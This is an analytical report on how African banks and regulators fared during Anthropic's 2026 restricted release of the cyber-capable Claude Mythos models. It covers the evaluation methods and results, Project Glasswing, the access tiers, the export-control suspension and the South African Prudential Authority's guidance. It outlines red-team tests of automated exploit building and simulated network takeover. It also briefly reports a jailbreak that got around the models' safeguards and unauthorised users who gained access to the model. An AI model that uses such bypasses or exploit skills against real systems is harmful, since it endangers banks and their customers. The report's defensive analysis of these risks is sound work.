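# African regulators and banks in the governance of frontier AI risk

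## Frontier AI risk and the ways an institution can take part in governing it

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given time. Companies in a few wealthy countries and China build almost all of them, and wealthy governments were among the first to set up public bodies to test them. Banks, central banks and financial regulators in Africa have mostly had to rely on what others chose to publish. This became a practical problem in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, and gave it only to organisations it selected. African banks use much of the same software as banks elsewhere, and their supervisors had to advise them about a model that most supervisors could not examine.

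The frontier moves, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary today, and a capability that one company keeps to itself this year may be on general sale the next. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, similarly define frontier systems as those that break new technological ground. Frontier risk is the large-scale harm that such capabilities make possible, for instance automated cyberattack, help with building weapons, or loss of human control over the system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. It also narrows its scope to risks that arise at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the previous year's edition had covered.

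The scope of "AI risk" matters for any argument about who takes part in governing it, because the term covers two different things. Capability risk comes from what a model can do. Some authors call this "model risk", a term that banks already use for errors in their statistical models. Deployment risk arises when a particular institution uses an AI system on particular people. A model that writes working attack code threatens a bank in Lusaka even if nobody in Zambia ever buys it. A credit-scoring system that wrongly refuses loans may be technically unremarkable, and it does damage only where a lender has installed it.

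Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, and others sell access through a website. In a restricted release, the developer makes the model available only to organisations it selects. Anthropic did this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme that initially included about 40 organisations. The aim is to give defenders a head start on attackers. Institutions outside the programme do not get that head start, and they cannot independently check the developer's account of the model.

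### Flaws, patches and the time between them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the program or sequence of steps that uses it. Someone who finds a vulnerability still has to develop an exploit for it. After the Mythos announcement, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that other frontier models could also find vulnerabilities, but that producing a working exploit with those models was not an automated process.

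A zero-day is a software flaw with no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it. An N-day is a known flaw that has a fix, which many users have not installed. According to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, specialists have often needed months or years to find a zero-day, validate it and build an attack that uses it, and AI systems now automate parts of that work. N-days account for more of the known attacks, although zero-days attract most of the attention. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the British agency's 2025 figures of more than 40,000 newly catalogued vulnerabilities, about 400 newly known to be exploited, and around 40 that were zero-days when first exploited. So roughly nine in ten of the exploited flaws were already public. The true share may be lower,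 because the count misses undetected attacks and zero-day attacks are probably harder to detect.

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw it fixes. A bank has to test the patch on a copy of its systems, find an hour when it can interrupt payments, and install it. If this takes longer than an attacker needs to build an exploit, the bank is exposed for the difference, and it controls only its own patching time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the bank needs 30 days and the attacker needs 45. The bank then finishes 15 days before the exploit is ready. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 3 days, the bank is exposed for 27 days.

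Graham Lee, chief executive of Capitec, South Africa's largest retail bank by customer numbers, told the South African news site TechCentral in April 2026 that banks once had months to patch their servers, then weeks, and that the window was still shrinking. Lee was seeking access to Mythos at the time and had a reason to stress the danger, but the New Zealand NCSC, which had no such stake, gives the same warning about newly published flaws. Banks may also take longer to install each patch, because they will have more of them to install. *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the British agency expects a "patch wave", a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws faster than before.

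Banks also share suppliers. South Africa's Prudential Authority (2026), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, warned in a communication of 24 April that frontier AI makes correlated incidents more likely among institutions that use the same technologies. One flaw in a widely used product can disrupt several banks on the same day, leaving customers whose cards fail without an easy alternative. The Prudential Authority told institutions to treat N-days (publicly known vulnerabilities) as urgent, particularly in older systems and those run by third parties, but said it saw no immediate crisis for the sector.

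How much of this advice an institution can follow depends heavily on its location and size. Large South African banks tend to have old core systems (the software that keeps balances and posts transactions), which makes every patch slower to test, but they have the staff to do the testing. Standard Bank told TechCentral that it employs more than 350 dedicated security professionals. In Kenya and several of its East African neighbours, many everyday payments run on mobile money, which customers hold with a telephone company and transfer by phone, so a flaw in one operator's platform could do more harm than a flaw in most banks. Small banks, microfinance lenders and savings cooperatives across the continent often have few or no security staff, and wait for vendors to tell them about flaws and send fixes. The New Zealand NCSC advises that people with security experience, or with knowledge of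 the system in question, should guide a frontier model and validate what it finds. Small lenders lack such people, so access to a model would do little for them on its own.

### Regulators of banks and testers of models

A prudential regulator supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and it is often part of the central bank, as in South Africa. The South African Prudential Authority's annual report for 2025/26 describes its work in licensing, "fit-and-proper" assessments of the people who run financial firms, supervision, and enforcement. The authority also supervises market infrastructures, the systems behind trading and settlement. These powers are considerable, but they apply only to financial firms. Bloomberg Government's *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls* (2026) recounts how Australia's prudential regulator threatened enforcement in April 2026 against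 banks, insurers and retirement funds that failed to control AI risks, but not against the company that had built the model.

An AI safety institute, which some governments now call a security institute, is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It ordinarily has no authority over banks, but a prudential regulator can act on its findings. For example, if an institute's testers discovered that a model could break into a common type of payment server, the regulator could require every bank using that type of server to address the risk. A country with a regulator but no institute has to get such findings from somebody else.

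Regulators almost everywhere know little about AI. *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (Global News, 2026) describes a study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which surveyed 130 central banks and financial authorities. Only 24 per cent collected data on how the firms they oversee were adopting AI, and another 43 per cent had no plans to start within two years. Harish Natarajan of the World Bank said at the study's launch that authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to use AI themselves. Regulators' knowledge of AI is therefore probably even more limited in much of Africa.

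### Four forms of participation

An institution can take part in governing frontier AI in four ways: by setting the agenda, having access to the models, producing evidence about them, and making the rules. It can do any one of these without the others, so readers learn little from a general statement that an institution was "included" or "excluded".

Setting the agenda means deciding which questions a body takes up, and when. In May 2026 Anthropic was due to brief the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body through which mainly G20 finance ministries, central banks and regulators monitor risks to the financial system. TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that the plan followed a request by Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England. Membership gives South Africa's two FSB representatives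 an opportunity to set the agenda, but in this case they could expect to hear a briefing that Bailey had requested.

Access means being able to run the model. In April 2026 JPMorgan could use Mythos, while Capitec had applied and was still in talks with Anthropic.

Producing evidence means testing a model, or studying its effects, and reporting the findings. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and judged it more capable at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. Producing evidence usually depends on access, and some institutions take part more fully than others. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda each have a nominee on the expert panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. This counts as taking part, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team kept full discretion over the content.

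Making the rules means writing requirements that others must follow. South Africa's Joint Standard on cybersecurity and cyber resilience, which the Prudential Authority calls the cornerstone of its expectations, tells financial institutions how to govern, detect, respond to and report cyber incidents. Any African country with a functioning regulator can make such rules for its own banks. The same is not true of rules for developers, such as what they must test before a release or who should receive a restricted model. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how European Union standards spread to countries that had no hand in drafting them, a process known as the "Brussels Effect". They argue that inclusion should mean a significant role in originating agreements, not just an invitation to sign a finished text. This demanding standard seems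 right for setting the agenda and making rules, but it is irrelevant to access, since a bank that can run the model has access regardless of who proposed the programme.

### The claim that wealthy countries dominate

Many researchers who work on AI in Africa believe that wealthy countries dominate the conversation about AI safety. Okolo and Raji name the United Kingdom and the United States in particular. Segun and colleagues write that nobody has meaningfully integrated African perspectives into the global debate. They found that the continent had no dedicated AI safety institute in 2025, and that only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had measurements for showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* notes that institutes were forming that same year in the United States, the United Kingdom,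 the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, agree that a small number of actors dominate, and point out that only one African country belongs to the international network of safety institutes. Most of their essay, though, is about African governments' own priorities. They hand-coded 35 speeches, press releases and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with the AI strategies of thirteen countries. All thirteen strategies put a high emphasis on development, but six (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania) rated low on safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's rated high. Where governments did discuss risk, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs. This suggests that Africa's absence from frontier AI governance is partly due to domestic priorities.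 It is limited evidence for the financial sector, however, because speeches by presidents and ministers are a poor guide to what a bank supervisor does about cyber risk. Iluobe and Selvan also caution that public framing does not necessarily reflect implementation.

The claim gains support if, in each of the four forms of participation, institutions in wealthy countries take part from the start while African ones join late or not at all, especially if the African institutions had asked to take part, as Capitec did in its application. Evidence that African institutions test frontier models themselves, put items on international agendas or shape rules that bind developers would count against it. So would evidence that wealthy countries were shut out too. In April 2026, European banking and regulatory sources told Reuters that they knew of no European financial institution with access to Mythos.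 If that remained true for long, it would suggest that a few American companies and the institutions closest to them dominate, rather than wealthy countries in general. Attendance at a summit should count for little either way unless it changed what the participants decided.

How active African institutions appear also depends on what counts as safety. The UK NCSC forecasts a "digital divide" by 2027 between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a larger number that do not, which is a concern about capability. The African Union's AI strategy, by contrast, gives prominence to environmental damage, discrimination, unemployment and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. If safety includes these harms, African institutions have been considerably more active than the narrow definition suggests.

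### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Governments held AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The African Union released its AI strategy in July 2024, and 49 of its member states endorsed a declaration on AI at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, the Prudential Authority wrote to South African institutions on 24 April, and news of the planned FSB briefing followed on 18 May. By October, bank regulators in the United States and Europe were increasing their scrutiny of AI, according to TechCentral's *Regulators fear AI could trigger the next banking crisis* (2026). *Regulators want answers on use of AI in financial sector* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported on 4 December that South African regulators were seeking comment on AI in finance, including whether firms rely too heavily on a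 few AI providers.

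## Claude Mythos Preview: which banks could test it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after a leak in late March revealed that the model existed. The company published its own test results the same day, and the British government's AI Security Institute later published an independent assessment. Most banks, in Africa and elsewhere, had to judge the danger from these two accounts.

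### What the tests found

The company's technical report, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), describes how researchers put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, then asked the model in a single paragraph to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, and ran the program to check. The researchers ran many copies at once and gave each a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy reviewed each report and filtered out trivial ones. This procedure found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which a large bank could easily afford.

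The larger advance was in turning flaws into working attacks. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview on the same flaws, it succeeded 181 times. The next version of Firefox had already fixed these flaws, and many of the 181 successful attempts may have used the same flaw. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the blog Schneier on Security, describes the result as 181 attacks on flaws that Mythos had found, although Opus 4.6 had found them.

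The researchers also ran the models against about a thousand open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control of the program. Opus 4.6 got past grade 2 only once. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten targets, all fully patched. Most of the new flaws the report describes are errors in how programs handle memory, which the researchers chose partly because they are easy to verify. A bank's own applications can fail in other ways, for example by letting the wrong employee approve a payment, and these results are weaker evidence about such flaws.

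Britain's AI Security Institute ran tests that were closer to a real attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level exercises that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden text. No model could complete such exercises before April 2025. The institute also simulated a company network that takes 32 steps to control fully, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took full control in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, from ARY News, reports that a newer version the institute tested a month later succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which the April version had failed to do.

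These simulated networks were easier targets than a large bank because they had no security staff watching for intruders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is therefore more worrying for a savings cooperative with no security staff than for Standard Bank, although nearly all the public discussion concerned large banks.

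### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's main concern was the model's skill at building complete attacks. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into components of an attack and then combine them. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so the company expected other developers' models to acquire it too. Anthropic also said it lacked safeguards reliable enough to block dangerous requests while allowing legitimate security work. These are hard to tell apart because a defender testing a system and a criminal attacking it may ask for the same thing.

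Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted programme, names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations also received the model because they build or maintain critical software. The total was about 50, although many press reports give 40. Eight weeks later Anthropic explained its selection more fully. It said a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

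Members could use the model to search their own systems and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ended, members would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words or code) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Members were to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

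An estimate based on the number of people affected favours companies whose software is widely used. South Africa has roughly 60 million people, so a bank that serves only South Africans could not reach 100 million even if every resident were a customer. But the 100 million figure was not a strict threshold, and JPMorgan was a founding partner, so a company could qualify without being mainly a software maker.

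### How many flaws, and how many fixes

Anthropic reported the first results on 22 May in an update with the same main title, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

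Anthropic states that the open-source flaws are in addition to those found for partners, but several news sites merged the two counts. The Hacker News (2026) treats the 6,202 open-source flaws as part of the partners' 10,000, and Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* (2026) places all 10,000 in open-source projects. Both sites also report 1,726 confirmed flaws, whereas Anthropic's text gives 1,587, counting only flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The larger number may come from the company's online dashboard, which covers flaws of every severity.

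The confirmed figures are much smaller than the headline ones. By 22 May reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 flaws. About 91 per cent of those checked were real, but only 1,094, or 62 per cent, deserved a high or critical rating. In April Carlini and colleagues had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. In the larger May sample, only 69 per cent of the real flaws kept a high or critical rating. The samples are not strictly comparable, but the model was probably less reliable at judging severity than the April figure suggested. Nobody outside the programme can check the partners' figure of 10,000 in the same way.

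Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that "almost none" had been patched and that Anthropic asks readers to trust it while withholding details. It also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Anthropic answers that most of the flaws were still within the usual 90 days for repair, that it probably missed some fixes, and that volunteer maintainers were so overloaded that some asked it to slow down. It also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, since most of the 530 were not.

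The complaint about secrecy is fair, although publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic has also published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it cannot alter them later. The British results support the claim that Mythos was unusually good at carrying out attacks, but the evidence that it was unusually good at finding flaws comes more from Anthropic and its partners. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 flaws while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the browser.

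### American banks first

JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic named. Reuters reported on 21 April, in an article carried by TechCentral, that the chief executives of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs had told investors their banks had the model. The report also cited unnamed sources as saying the same of Bank of America and Citigroup. According to S&P Global (2026), Bank of New York Mellon also confirmed its access on an earnings call. Within weeks of the announcement, at least six large American banks had the model or reportedly had it. The US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had meanwhile called in Wall Street banks to discuss it.

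European banks were told they would be next. Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom, Ireland and northern Europe said in a Bloomberg interview on 16 April that British banks would get access within a week (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks*, 2026). Later that month, Retail Banker International, citing Reuters, reported that banks elsewhere in Europe might get it within days or weeks, subject to security checks. On 8 May a source told S&P Global that eurozone banks still did not have it, and the Bank of England would not comment on British banks. India's national payments company was also seeking early access for itself and a few banks, but testing with local data was hard to arrange because Anthropic ran the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States.

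In the first month, a few American banks could test Claude Mythos Preview, but nearly all other banks, including Deutsche Bank and Capitec, could not. Unlike African banks, British banks could use the findings of an institute in their own country.

### Capitec, Standard Bank and Absa

South Africa's large banks responded in different ways. On 22 April, two days before the Prudential Authority wrote to the industry, Capitec's chief executive, Lee, told TechCentral that the bank's application had cleared a first stage with Amazon Web Services (AWS) before direct talks with Anthropic began. AWS was a Glasswing partner and one of the companies through which participants could use the model.

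Standard Bank said it was following Mythos through public information and working with its technology partners. It relied on security suppliers, many of which, it said, were directly testing AI-based tools. ING in the Netherlands and UBS in Switzerland described much the same arrangement to S&P Global, so this was normal for a large bank outside the United States. A supplier with access to Mythos can improve the products it sells to the bank and warn of flaws in widely used software. But it does not normally examine programs the bank has written itself, unless the bank hires it to do so and hands over the code.

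Johnson Idesoh, Absa's chief information and technology officer, told TechCentral in May that the bank planned to use "super agents", AI systems that scan its own software for weaknesses, and would have to install patches faster. He also said that Absa had dealt directly with Anthropic and other members of Glasswing, but this does not establish that the bank could run Mythos. A bank can build scanning agents on commercially available models, which Anthropic says find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Idesoh was describing plans, so his remarks are not evidence of how well the agents work.

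### The case for a narrow release

Each additional organisation with access adds a place where the model could leak or an employee could misuse it. Even with access limited to a small group, members of a private online forum had been using Mythos since around the day of the announcement, though apparently not for hacking, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Uninvited Users Access Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026). A wider release would also have given criminals the model before software makers had fixed the vulnerabilities it could find. The independent developer Willison backed the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

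Some of the banks left waiting agreed. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that everyone was trying to get access and that it was right to limit it for the time being. Lee, whose own application was pending, said that attackers and defenders had usually obtained new tools at about the same time, and called it "a very good thing" that Anthropic had let defenders go first. His support deserves some weight because he could have promoted his bid without praising the restriction, although an applicant has a reason to be polite about the company that will decide on its application.

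A bank also benefits when somebody else fixes the software it uses. Mythos Preview, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library installed on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that a customer's device checks to confirm that a bank's website is genuine. Once the library's maker fixed it and device manufacturers passed on the fix, customers in Lusaka were as well protected as those in New York, whether or not their bank took part in Glasswing. This may be most of the benefit available to small lenders that buy all their software, provided that their suppliers were in the programme or used the repaired components.

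Only the bank itself will repair the code it has written, the connections between its systems, and the changes it has made to purchased software. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all institutions should have access to Mythos Preview, partly to keep competition fair, and some banks without the model asked whether JPMorgan had gained an advantage. Anthropic says the model was also useful for more than finding flaws, and that it helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

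An invented example shows how far early access could matter. Suppose that selected organisations start using the restricted model on day 0 and that attackers obtain a comparable one on day 180. (In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months.)

In the first case, the flaw is in a shared library. The library's maker finds it on day 20 and publishes a patch on day 34. Attackers then need 3 days to build an exploit, and the bank needs 30 days to install the patch. In the second case, the flaw is in the bank's own code. The bank needs 60 days with the model to find it and 30 days to fix it, while attackers with a comparable model need 10 days to find and exploit it.

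| | Flaw in a shared library | Flaw in own code, bank gets the model on day 180 | Flaw in own code, bank gets the model on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can exploit it | Day 37 | Day 190 | Day 190, if it is still there |
| Bank has closed it | Day 64 | Day 270 | Day 90 |
| Days of exposure | 27 | 80 | 0 |

Early access would barely shorten the 27 days, which depend almost entirely on how fast the bank installs patches, but it would eliminate the 80 days. The numbers are invented, and the 10 days are probably pessimistic, because attackers usually cannot read a bank's private code and have to probe it from outside. A bank could also shorten its exposure by scanning its code with an ordinary commercial model before day 180, as Absa's plan implies. Still, the example suggests that restricted access most disadvantages institutions that write much of their own software and have the staff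 to repair it. In Africa these are mainly the largest banks and the mobile-money operators.

### Wider access from June, and the suspension

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they came from more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. The company did not name the countries. The Financial Times reported the expansion in *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, and the Australian trade publication IDM repeats its list of countries: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and India.

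None of these countries is African, but the list has only 14 names, so at least two countries are missing, and Anthropic declined to confirm it. New Zealand and Belgium are on the list, though they have far fewer people than South Africa, Kenya or Nigeria. A small home market therefore did not keep an organisation out, perhaps because those admitted sell software abroad. Business Today (2026) names NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency among the new members, so European public bodies had gained access about eight weeks after the announcement. No report named an African public body.

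A week later Anthropic released two new models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reported on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while access to Claude Mythos 5 was restricted. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model, but Fable passes sensitive requests about cybersecurity or biology to a less capable one. A bank could therefore buy Fable 5 for most work but not use the underlying model's full capabilities to test security. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had by then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

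The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both new models. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, American and foreign, and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this was the only way to comply. The order did not name Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its other models would keep working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

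The reason for the order remains disputed. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reported that Amazon had told the administration about a "jailbreak" of Mythos 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. It also reported that the White House was worried about Chinese access. Anthropic understood the concern to be a bypass of Fable 5. Since the two models differ only in their safeguards, both descriptions may refer to the same technique. Anthropic, defending its own product, said that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' public models could find without any bypass. It also said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

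The government authorised Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited group a few days before it lifted the general ban, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) dates the end of the controls to 30 June, 18 days after they began, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Few banks can have come to depend on a model that had been on sale for three days, so the interruption matters less to African institutions than the legal position. The order was aimed at foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not comply in any other way. If Anthropic had been able to separate customers by nationality, a bank in Johannesburg would have lost the model while JPMorgan's American staff kept it.

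### The access rules at the end of 2026

In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities through security companies' products, according to *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team. This suits a bank like Standard Bank, which already relied on such companies.

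The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic turned its existing process for approving security professionals into a three-tier scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists Mythos models in all three tiers. Organisations and individuals can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as checking flaws and responding to attacks. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An organisation has to prove its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it has certain controls, which from 15 December include phishing-resistant login. A large South African bank should be able to meet these conditions, but a small microfinance lender might not. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, also has to wait for a further safeguard that was not yet generally available.

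Red Team Access lets organisations simulate attacks on their own systems. Applicants need to show that they have qualified testers and a proper security programme, for instance through a recognised certificate. Specialized Access is for high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids and the networks that transfer money between banks. Existing Glasswing members are moving to this tier. Anthropic reviews every application for it together with the US government, so American officials would take part in the decision if the operator of an African country's interbank payment system applied to test that system at this level.

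As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report that Capitec or any other African institution has obtained Mythos Preview or a later Mythos model. Some may have access without having announced it, because Anthropic does not publish a full list of members and banks often do not disclose their security tools. Since October, African banks that want to test their own code have also been able to use an application process with published conditions, which did not exist when Capitec applied in April.

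## South Africa: the Prudential Authority's response

On 24 April 2026, the Prudential Authority wrote to every institution it supervises, from the largest banks to small cooperative lenders, few of which could expect to run Mythos themselves. Capitec had already applied for the model. A separate body, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA), oversees how financial firms treat their customers.

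### The April communication

In a three-page document, the Prudential Authority argued that frontier AI weakens any defence that relies on periodic scans, patching cycles and manual responses. It noted that people had already used AI to find flaws and automate attacks, but said Mythos marked a significant acceleration. It added that institutions could also use such capabilities to defend themselves. The Authority saw no immediate crisis for the South African sector, and said its supervisors would now focus less on whether institutions were aware of the risk and more on whether they could act on it.

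The Prudential Authority gave no data to support its reassurance. The judgment was plausible, since few organisations had the model and British testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. But a bank supervisor also has a reason to sound calm, because frightened customers can withdraw their money.

The Authority expects institutions to rank flaws by how easily attackers could exploit them, instead of by volume. Scanning software can report thousands of flaws in a large bank, and a team that counts how many it has closed will be tempted to start with the easy ones. Attackers are known to use only a small fraction of catalogued flaws, so much of that effort could be wasted. If attack code is already circulating for a moderate flaw in an internet-facing payment system, that flaw should usually be fixed before a severe one on a machine that outsiders cannot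 reach.

Frontier models make this ranking harder because they change which flaws attackers can exploit. Mythos could combine several flaws into one attack, so a flaw that looks harmless on its own may not be. A bank can look up which flaws attackers already use, but it needs access to a restricted model, or help from somebody who has it, to learn which flaws that model could use.

Institutions should also detect and respond to attacks "at machine speed", which in practice means letting software act before a person has reviewed the threat. For example, a program might lock an account that suddenly copies thousands of customer records at night. The Authority singles out automated service accounts, the logins that programs use to connect to one another, for continuous checks. Such accounts are easy to neglect because no employee uses them daily. However, an automated response to a false alarm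 could cut off a working payment system.

This is partly why the communication addresses boards. The Authority wants them to settle in advance who may order containment and recovery, so that staff don't have to search for the right executive before disconnecting a server. Boards should also review their risk appetite, the amount of risk they have agreed to accept, against shorter attack times. A board that once accepted a 30-day wait for patches may have assumed that attackers would need longer than that to build an exploit.

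An institution without Mythos can follow the instruction to treat N-days as urgent more easily than the others, provided it does not have to wait for a supplier's fix. The Prudential Authority concluded that the foundations of resilience remain within each institution's control. That is truer of Standard Bank than of a small lender that rents its software. In its *Response to Consultation* on the FSB's draft guidance for financial firms adopting AI, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority pointed out that institutions in emerging economies rely disproportionately on outside technology providers and often run old systems. In its own reply to the FSB, the Prudential Authority called the lack of practical advice on scaling expectations to an institution's size the largest gap in the draft. Its April communication has the same gap, because it sets one list of expectations for all institutions.

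### The Joint Standard behind it

The communication created no new legal duties. The binding rules are in Joint Standard 2 of 2024, which the two authorities published in May 2024 and took effect on 1 June 2025. *FSCA publishes final joint standard on cybersecurity and cyber resilience requirements* (De la Harpe, 2024) lists banks, insurers, retirement funds and their administrators, and managers of collective investment schemes among the institutions the standard binds. ITWeb's *The Joint Standard 2 for Cyber Security and Resilience* adds credit rating agencies and financial services providers. Neither list includes technology suppliers or AI developers, so the standard affects them only through its requirements for their customers.

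Open Security Architecture's *South Africa Joint Standard 2 of 2024* lists 21 requirements, including patching, access control, monitoring, testing, third-party management and reporting to regulators. Much of the April communication is therefore a request for institutions to meet existing legal requirements faster.

Institutions must notify the authorities of material cyber incidents. On 1 September 2026 the Financial Sector Conduct Authority and the Prudential Authority issued a template for these notices in *Joint Communication 5 of 2026*. The template also covers incidents under a companion standard on information technology governance, in force since November 2024. A common form should make it easier to notice when several institutions have suffered the same attack, which matters if frontier AI makes correlated incidents more likely. But the notices will not alert the authorities to intrusions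 that institutions have not detected.

Joint standards have legal force under the Financial Sector Regulation Act of 2017. The authorities can direct an institution to comply and can impose financial penalties for a breach. Falling short of the April communication is not itself a breach, although supervisors may ask the institution why it fell short, and the same weakness may breach the standard.

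### What the Authority could verify

Fundi Tshazibana, the Prudential Authority's chief executive, discussed Mythos in a speech at the University of Johannesburg on 8 May. In the published text, *Regulation and supervision of the financial sector* (2026), Tshazibana said there was still no independent verification that all of Anthropic's claims were valid. Two weeks earlier, the Authority had called the model's capabilities "real". The two statements are compatible because Britain's AI Security Institute had confirmed that Mythos could attack simulated networks, but its tests did not establish how many serious flaws the model had found in the world's operating systems and browsers.

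Neither the communication nor the speech mentions the Authority testing a frontier model or a developer briefing it. The speech dwelt on missing verification and would have been a natural place to mention either, so probably neither had happened by then. This evidence is fairly weak, since regulators often keep such contacts confidential, and it does not cover the months that followed.

A supervisor without access to Mythos can still ask a bank how long its last urgent patch took to install, review the results of its security tests, and check whether the board has decided who may shut down a system. To establish whether Mythos would find a way into that bank's core software, or whether Anthropic's severity ratings are right, it has to rely on Anthropic, foreign institutes, or banks and suppliers that have used the model. A bank that reported its own results would be disclosing its own weaknesses,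 so the Authority would need staff able to judge what it had left out.

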